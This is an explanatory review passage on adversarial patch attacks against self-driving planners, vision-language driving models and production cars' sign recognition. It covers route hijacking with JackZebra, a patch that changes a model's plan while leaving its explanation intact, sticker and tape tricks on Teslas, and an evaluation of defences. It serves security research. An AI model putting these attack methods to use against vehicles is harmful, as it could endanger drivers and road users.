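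Scoring only a model's text could also miss an attack entirely. *Say the Same, Act Differently* (2026) describes patches for NVIDIA's Alpamayo, each optimised for one video clip. The objective rewards a shift in the planned path and penalises changes in the model's text. If such a patch works as intended, the model plans a different path but its written explanation barely changes.

### Scoring a planned path on NAVSIM

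Bouzidi and colleagues scored the path itself, using NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded drives in US cities and Singapore. A planner receives camera images from one moment and proposes a path. Software then simulates a car following that path and calculates a score:

$$\text{PDMS}=NC\times DAC\times(w_1\,EP+w_2\,TTC+w_3\,C+w_4\,DDC)$$

$NC$ is 1 if the car causes no collision and 0 otherwise, so causing one collision reduces the score for that scene to zero. $DAC$ is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area and 0 otherwise. The terms in brackets reward progress, a safe time to collision, comfort and driving in the right direction, with weights $w_1$ to $w_4$. Bouzidi and colleagues call the evaluation closed-loop because it simulates the car's movement, but the planner never receives new images from where the car ends up.

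They attacked four research planners: DiffusionDrive and three versions of GTRS. Each planner has a fixed list of 20 to 16,384 candidate paths. A neural network gives each path $v$ a score $\ell_v$, and the planner chooses

$$v^{*}=\arg\max_v \ell_v.$$

A patch can cause a large change of course in these planners by raising an unsafe path's score just above the safe path's. The planners have no separate geometric check that could then reject the unsafe path.

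The attack was white-box. The researchers digitally pasted the patch onto the nearest vehicle 5 to 10 metres ahead, scaled to half the width and height of the vehicle's bounding box. They also tested a random pattern, which serves the same purpose as the plain squares in printed-patch tests. The table gives results for one driving log and all the logs they used.

| Planner | ASR in one log, random → optimised | ASR in all logs, random → optimised | Collision rate in all logs: no patch / random / optimised |
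|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 100% → 100% | 44.8% → 68.7% | 1.3% / 2.2% / 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 0% → 100% | 55.2% → 61.2% | 9.3% / 9.2% / 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 100% → 100% | 47.8% → 50.7% | 2.6% / 2.6% / 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0% → 100% | 41.8% → 52.2% | 0.7% / 0.7% / 2.9% |

The 100% rates arise largely because an attack counts as successful if it lowers the driving score by any amount. The all-log rates are multiples of 1/67, which suggests that the researchers used 67 logs and compared one average score per log. If so, a single log can give only 0% or 100%. On GTRS-Aug, the random pattern lowered the score by 0.01%, which was enough for a 100% ASR.

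Bouzidi and colleagues call that result spurious and write that the random pattern left collision rates unchanged. But they also report 100% for the random pattern on DiffusionDrive, where the score fell by 9.5% and the collision rate rose from 16.7% to 25.0%. Part of the optimised patch's effect on DiffusionDrive in that log may therefore come from covering the vehicle ahead.

Across all logs, the random pattern's ASR was between 42% and 55%. A pattern with no consistent effect would have roughly this ASR, because small changes in the score would be negative about half the time. For GTRS-Aug, the optimised patch succeeded in only two more logs than the random one, but it raised the collision rate from 2.6% to 9.1%, whereas the random pattern left it unchanged. The ASR does not reflect this danger because it counts a trivial drop in score the same as a crash.

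The choice of log also affects the results. Without any patch, DiffusionDrive caused collisions in 16.7% of the single log's scenes but only 1.3% across all logs, although the researchers call the log representative. The log probably contained only about 12 scenes, since its collision rates are multiples of 1/12. If so, DiffusionDrive's increase from 16.7% to 33.3% means four collisions instead of two.

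The all-log collision rates are the study's best evidence, and they show that the optimised pattern clearly affects DiffusionDrive. But even these rates may be too high for a patch in a new place, because the supplement describes training one patch per log and testing it on the same scenes. The collision rates of up to 50% emphasised in the study's abstract come from a different attack, which altered pixels throughout the camera image.

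Bouzidi and colleagues found that such pixel changes had almost no effect when transferred between DiffusionDrive and GTRS. They attribute this to differences in the networks and in image resolution. Fernandez and colleagues report high transfer rates, but for large patches and language models, so both results could be right.

### Scoring where the car goes

A planned path that looks safe in an open-loop test can still be dangerous. When NVIDIA ran Alpamayo 2 Super in closed-loop simulation on 913 reconstructed scenes, it found collisions and close encounters that open-loop scores had not shown. *AD²* notes that attack researchers still rarely use closed-loop tests.

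JackZebra, an attack by Sun and colleagues, tries to divert a car to a different destination. A vehicle ahead of the target car carries a screen showing a patch that changes in response to the target's movement. The team tested two models in CARLA: SimLingo, a vision-language-action model, and TCP, a much smaller end-to-end network without a language model. They took 13 routes from the Bench2Drive benchmark and paired each with three alternative routes, containing one, two or three intersections. A run counted as a success if the car came within a small radius, such as 6 metres, of the attacker's destination before time ran out.

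| Intersections | SimLingo | TCP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| 2 | 12 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| 3 | 10 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| All | 34 of 39 | 34 of 39 |

At the system level, the attack reached its goal in 87% of runs, although the car's steering changed in the intended direction after only about 73% of patch switches for SimLingo and 78% for TCP. The attacker could correct a failed switch with the next one. Some unsuccessful runs ended because the simulator crashed, so they are not evidence that the models resisted the attack.

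When the team added LGS, one of the defences from the detector comparison, to TCP, successful attacks on routes with one intersection fell from 13 of 14 to 9 of 14. In the four additional failures, the car still completed 98% to 99% of the attacker's route before drifting away. LGS therefore appears effective under a success rule that counts only arrival, even though it hardly stopped the diversion.

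Sun and colleagues also varied the weather and light on one route. The car followed the attacker's whole route in 11 of 14 conditions. Two of the three failures were in heavy rain, and the third was in low sun, when reflections changed the patch's colours. The reported comparisons do not include a lead vehicle with a blank or random screen. That control would show how much of the diversion came from the patches and how much from the model's tendency to follow a car in front.

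The physical test used a small model car indoors, with a phone as the attacker's screen. TCP ran on a separate server, which received the camera images over Wi-Fi and returned steering commands. The car was always told to go straight. In one room, its average steering angle was 1.4 degrees to the right without a patch, 20.5 degrees to the left with the "left" patch and 13.1 degrees to the right with the "right" patch. The patches thus steered a real vehicle in a closed loop, but the test had no traffic and the car had no destination.

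### What this means for commercial vehicles

None of these tests used a production car. Apart from the general models in PhysPatch, the targets were research or development models.

| Study | Target | Output scored | Closed-loop? | Random-pattern control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Comparative Analysis* | Three vision-language driving models | Recommended action | Described as such, but no vehicle outcome | No |
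| Guo and colleagues | 12 general multimodal models | Description of one image | No | No |
| Bouzidi and colleagues | Four end-to-end planners | Simulated path | No new camera images | Yes |
| Sun and colleagues | SimLingo and TCP | Route and destination | Yes | No |

The studies show that driving models remain vulnerable to patches even without a detector. JackZebra provides the strongest evidence that a patch can control an end-to-end model over a whole drive, and the NAVSIM study the clearest evidence that the optimised pattern matters. Neither gives a success rate for attacks on commercial cars, because a manufacturer may add a geometric safety check, use radar or laser scanners, or train its model on far more data, and any of these could change the outcome.

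Open models could also help an attacker. NVIDIA's licence allows companies to put smaller models derived from Alpamayo 2 Super into commercial products. An attacker could then optimise a patch on the public model and try it on a car that uses a derived one. These studies did not test whether such a patch would still work on the derived model.

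## Tests on production cars

Carmakers rarely publish the networks in their cars, so researchers usually have to test production cars as black boxes. They design a pattern using their own model, drive the car past a printed copy and record how the car responds. The tests of 2019 and 2020 covered only a few cars, and most of the altered signs and stickers were not adversarial patches in the usual sense. In a later study, researchers drove four car models past patches from published papers, so academic success rates can be compared more directly with results on commercial systems.

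### Early tests on single cars

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) attacked the system that reads speed signs in one unnamed car. They trained their own classifiers on the speed signs in GTSRB and optimised patterns that could cover the whole sign. They kept the patterns grey to make them look like wear or sun damage.

To avoid printing hundreds of full-size signs, the team first displayed about 1,500 altered signs on a television and photographed them from several angles, 7 to 15 metres away. They then ran a different classifier on the photographs. Each sign's score was the share of views that this classifier got wrong, counting only views in which it classified the clean version correctly. About 100 signs scored above 90%, and the team chose by hand which of these to print.

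The researchers placed the printed signs around a test track, mixed with clean ones, and drove past at 30 to 70 km/h while recording the sign reader's output from the car's internal data network. About 40% of the altered signs fooled the car, and did so on almost every lap. The researchers had expected fewer than 5% to work on an unfamiliar system, but the 40% figure includes only signs that had already passed two rounds of selection.

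The experiment was also a small test of whether laboratory scores predict a car's behaviour. Every printed sign had fooled the second classifier in more than 90% of views, yet more than half failed to fool the car. The team did not print any low-scoring signs, so the results don't show whether higher-scoring signs were more likely to work.

The results here also depend on how success is defined. When the car gave no reading, Morgulis and colleagues counted the attack as a failure, because they consider ignoring an altered sign a valid response. In a hiding attack, the same response would count as a success. They counted the attack as a success when the sign reader froze for about a minute.

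Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes tests of lane keeping on a Tesla Model S with 2018 software. The researchers first tried to hide a lane line. This worked only with markings that a driver would probably notice, and the researchers concluded that the car's lane recognition was robust. They then put a few small stickers on the road at an intersection, and the car treated them as a continuation of its lane. With automatic steering on, it followed them into the oncoming lane. The researchers don't report how many attempts they made, so the test has no success rate.

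Tencent Keen Security Lab published a reply from Tesla with its findings. In it, Tesla called the lane test "not a real-world concern" because a driver can take over at any time with the steering wheel or brakes. Tesla also told FreightWaves, for *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road*, that the findings did not qualify for a bug bounty, its payment for reporting security flaws. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, however, called the research "solid work", the South China Morning Post reported. In its reply, Tesla did not dispute that the stickers misled the car. Its argument relies on an attentive driver, so it would not apply to a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel.

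McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports tests on two 2016 Teslas with cameras from Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems. The researchers began with several adversarial stickers on a 35 mph sign and removed them one at a time. They found that a two-inch strip of black tape lengthening the middle stroke of the 3 was enough to make the camera read 85. A cruise-control feature then set its target speed to the false limit, and the car accelerated until the driver braked.

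McAfee's result is system-level because the car changed speed. However, the final piece of tape was not an optimised pattern, and it made the 3 look a little more like an 8. The production camera was also easier to fool than McAfee's webcam classifier, which had required several stickers in particular places. Testing only that classifier would have understated the car's weakness.

McAfee told The Register (2020) that it had run 125 tests on a Model X over four days. While the car was moving, the camera did not always misread the sign, but whenever it did, the cruise control adopted the wrong speed. In very limited testing, McAfee could not fool a 2020 vehicle with a newer Mobileye camera. A result from one production car may therefore not hold for cars with newer hardware.

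### Published patches on four car models

In a 2024 study, Wang and colleagues tested whether patches from the research literature work on commercial traffic-sign recognition in cars. They took three published hiding attacks and optimised each on two surrogate detectors, models that an attacker uses when the target is inaccessible. They put the patterns on stop signs and speed-limit signs and drove four car models past them, making three runs for each combination of car, sign, attack and surrogate.

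The tests covered five functions, where a function is one car's ability to read one type of sign. Three attacks and two surrogate models gave six patch patterns for each type of sign, making 30 combinations of pattern and function. The patches worked in 2 of the 30, or 6.67%. The average success rate in the papers that introduced the three attacks was 51.6%.

Both successful attacks targeted the same car's stop-sign function, and each worked in all three runs. No attack worked on that car's speed-limit function. One of the successful attacks had the lowest published transfer rate, so the published rates predicted neither the overall level of success nor the ranking of the attacks. The evidence about ranking is weak because it rests on only two successes.

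The two percentages may also measure different things, because success rates in this literature are usually shares of images or video frames, while the 6.67% is a share of combinations tested on a moving car.

Three runs are too few to say much about any one combination, since an attack that works half the time would still fail all three 12.5% of the time. But the other 28 combinations together had no successes in 84 runs, which would be practically impossible if the attacks worked about half the time on these cars.

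An attacker can choose the target and needs only one pattern that works. One of the five functions (20%) failed against at least one of the six patterns. Five functions is a small sample, but 20% describes the danger to a particular car better than the 6.67% average, which includes patterns that an attacker would discard after a trial.

### How sign memory affects an attack

Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars, once they have recognised a sign, keep it in memory as they drive on, even if the camera no longer detects it. They call this spatial memorization. By contrast, the short-term tracking in open-source driving software drops an object after a set number of missed frames.

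A hiding attack on such a car has to work throughout the approach, because a single recognition is enough to store the sign. An appearing attack has to work only once. Wang and colleagues expressed this in two measures of success for the whole sign-recognition system, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks. If the approach has $n$ segments and the attack succeeds in segment $i$ with probability $a_i$, independently of the other segments, then

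$$\text{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}a_i,\qquad \text{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-a_i).$$

With five segments and a 50% chance of success in each, a hiding attack succeeds with probability $0.5^5$, or 3.1%. An appearing attack fails only if it fails in all five segments, so it succeeds with probability $1-0.5^5$, or 96.9%. The table gives other examples.

| Success in each of five segments | Hiding attack (SysHA) | Appearing attack (SysAA) |
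|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 41.0% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 80% | 32.8% | Over 99.9% |
| 95% | 77.4% | Over 99.9% |

When Wang and colleagues rescored published white-box hiding attacks in this way, the success rates fell, because SysHA can never be higher than an attack's success rate in its weakest segment. An attack that succeeds 95% of the time in four segments and 20% in the fifth averages 80% but has a SysHA of 16%.

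The result depends on how many segments the approach is divided into. An attack with a 90% success rate in every segment has a SysHA of 59% with five segments and 35% with ten. The assumption that segments are independent matters even more. If a patch is equally likely to work for the whole approach or not at all, SysHA and SysAA are both 50%, and memory makes no difference.

Under SysHA, a late recognition also counts as a complete defence. The RP2 patch optimised for distant signs hid the sign in 81% of frames at 15 to 20 metres but only 7% at 4 to 5 metres, so its SysHA would be at most about 6%. But at 25 mph, recognising the sign at 5 metres would be too late for the car to stop. SysHA is better at predicting whether a sign ever appears on the dashboard than whether the car stops in time.

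### Does memory explain the low success rate?

Wang and colleagues suggest that sign memory is a major reason why the attacks did so much worse on cars than in the original papers, but their results give only limited support for this. The one car without sign memory resisted every attack, so memory was not necessary for resisting them. Both successful attacks were on a single car, which must have been one of the three with memory, so memory was not enough to stop every attack either.

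Four cars are too few to rule out memory as a cause. The car without memory may have a detector that is harder to fool, and the successful patches may have worked at every distance. But those patches must have been very consistent to defeat a system with memory in all three runs. Even a 50% chance of three successes would require a SysHA of about 79%, which in the five-segment example means succeeding in at least 95% of cases in each segment.

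Poor transfer is another likely cause. The patterns were optimised on surrogate detectors, and the cars probably use different ones. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) pasted an appearing version of the SIB attack onto 1,000 digital scenes. YOLOv3, the detector the attack was designed for, reported a stop sign in 98.6% of scenes. The average on seven other detectors was only about 5%. None of these tests involved memory, so a change of detector alone can produce a drop as large as the one on the cars.

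Researchers could separate the two causes by testing the same patch on the same car with sign memory on and off, or by inspecting the detector's output for each frame. Both methods normally require the manufacturer's help.

### Limits of the four-car study

Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph in sunny weather. At that speed, a camera recording 30 frames a second captures about 13 frames per metre, compared with about two at 35 mph. A slow car therefore has more chances to recognise a patched sign and store it, so these tests may understate how often hiding attacks would succeed at normal speed. Motion blur at higher speeds could help or hinder the attack, so the tests might instead overstate its success. The results do not cover rain or darkness.

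The team rebuilt the published attacks, so some failures may be due to differences from the originals. Ma and colleagues, some of whom worked on the four-car study, later reported that the official code for SIB was unavailable and that the paper on FTE left out settings needed to reproduce it fairly.

The largest limit is that the researchers judged success by whether the dashboard displayed the sign, not by whether the car braked or changed speed. UC Irvine (2025), where the study originated, warned in a press release that such attacks could lead to emergency braking, speeding and other violations. The tests show that an attack can change what one car displays, but whether it also changes how a car drives depends on the vehicle. In 2020, McAfee moved from stop signs to speed limits because, in its account, cars did not yet use stop signs to apply the brakes. If a car uses a sign only to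 inform the driver, hiding it removes a reminder but does not affect the car's motion.

### Making a car recognise a false sign

If sign memory works as Wang and colleagues describe, appearing attacks should be much easier than hiding attacks. Wang told UC Irvine that memory made faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected".

Ma and colleagues tested this kind of attack on cars from two leading brands. Their method, DiffSign, uses an image generator to make pictures that a detector recognises as a traffic sign but that are meant to look to people like graffiti or a logo. They optimised the pictures on YOLOv5, partly because earlier patches made on that detector had fooled commercial cars.

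One of the cars did not recognise stop signs, so the team mainly used a picture designed to be read as a 5 km/h speed limit. On another car, they also tested one designed to be read as a "Children Crossing" sign. They placed the pictures directly ahead of the car or to the side and drove past ten times in each set-up, on a sunny afternoon. Between runs, they moved the car away from the site and made sure its sign memory was clear. An observer in the back seat watched the displays and saw the false sign in 97% of runs.

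As sign memory predicts, DiffSign's success rate on cars was higher than the 6.67% for hiding attacks, but the two studies also used different attacks, signs and cars. DiffSign transferred well even between research detectors without memory. In outdoor tests of the stop-sign picture, its frame-level ASR was 64% to 100% on six detectors that the team had not optimised it for. Memory may therefore explain only part of the high rate on cars.

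The pictures may also succeed partly because they resemble signs. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought a DiffSign picture contained a real sign. In another test, images without the word "STOP" fooled the detector 82% of the time, but the rate fell to 54% when the team also removed the sign's usual shape, colour and pattern. Ma and colleagues do not report any drives past an ordinary picture with a similar shape and colours, which would show how much of the 97% depends on the optimisation.

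As in the four-car study, a success meant only that the sign appeared on a display. To estimate the effect on driving, the team tested a false stop sign in a simulator. The simulated car stopped unnecessarily in all ten runs with DiffSign. It did so in none with SIB, because the detector recognised the SIB picture only at close range, too late to affect the car's decision. That late recognition would still count as a success under SysAA, so SysAA, like SysHA, predicts what a car displays better than how it drives.

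Researchers made a Tesla on Autopilot stop in the middle of the road by inserting road signs into an advertisement on a digital billboard, according to a paper abstract reproduced in *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (Schneier, 2020). Each false sign was visible for only a fraction of a second. The images depicted signs and were not optimised patterns, so this is not a result about adversarial patches. But it shows that a brief false detection can affect a car's movement, which none of the display-based tests measured.

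### Defences

Neither of the two recent studies tested a defence on a car. Wang and colleagues left defences to future work, and Ma and colleagues tried theirs only on research models. Mobileye told McAfee in 2019 that newer versions of its camera dealt with the altered speed signs, and the test of the 2020 vehicle slightly supports this claim. But McAfee could not tell which change had made the difference, so the test does not show that any particular defence works.

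Results on research models give little reason to expect an easy solution. Ma and colleagues tested three of the defences that Zheng and colleagues had ranked on photographs of people. The DiffSign attack still succeeded in 83% of cases against NAPGuard, 58% against SAC and 44% against NutNet. NutNet, which had the highest average score in that ranking, also reduced the detection rate for genuine traffic signs to 4%. A car with this version of NutNet would miss nearly every sign even without an attack. The ranking on people therefore did not predict whether the defence would be usable for signs.

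ContraNet, a defence that checks whether an image's meaning matches the detector's label, caught DiffSign pictures without text but missed some with text. Simple filters such as JPEG compression and blurring stopped some attacks at high strength, but not all.

A car's ordinary safety features might also limit the damage. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) examines this for openpilot, taking into account automatic emergency braking and driver intervention. It notes that earlier studies often tested emergency braking separately rather than as part of the whole driver-assistance system. Emergency braking could prevent a collision with a vehicle that the main system has missed, but it would be less useful against a hidden stop sign, because there may be nothing in the car's path until cross traffic arrives.

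### Crash records and safety standards

Tests on cars show what an attack can do under controlled conditions, but not whether anyone has used one on a public road. In its 2019 reply to Tencent's report, Tesla wrote that it had never seen a customer affected by any of the research. This is a manufacturer's statement about its own cars, and it predates most of the tests described here.

Incident databases can include demonstrations. The AI Incident Database, for example, contains an account of the Tencent tests, which researchers staged, so counting its entries does not give the number of attacks on the public.

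If official crash records contained no patch attacks, that would be some evidence against frequent attacks with serious, obvious consequences, but it would not show that cars are resistant. To identify an attack, an investigator would have to suspect a patch and find it before someone removed it. In the car's data, a sign hidden by a patch could look like one hidden by dirt or glare. When a driver is responsible for supervising the car, a report might record only that the driver ran a stop sign. Needless braking that causes no collision might never be reported.

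The absence of attacks could also mean that attackers have little reason to use patches. Someone who wants to cause a crash at a junction can remove the stop sign, which works on human drivers too. The low use of patches would then be weak evidence of how often they would succeed.

A safety standard that required patch tests would have the same measurement problems as the research. Four of the five functions in the study by Wang and colleagues would have passed a test that used a fixed set of published patches, though nobody had optimised a patch against those cars. A stricter test could give the evaluator access to the car's detector and record whether the vehicle stopped at normal speeds, with plain stickers as controls. It would also need to include false signs, because a system that stores every sign it recognises could do well against hiding attacks and still be easy to fool with a poster.
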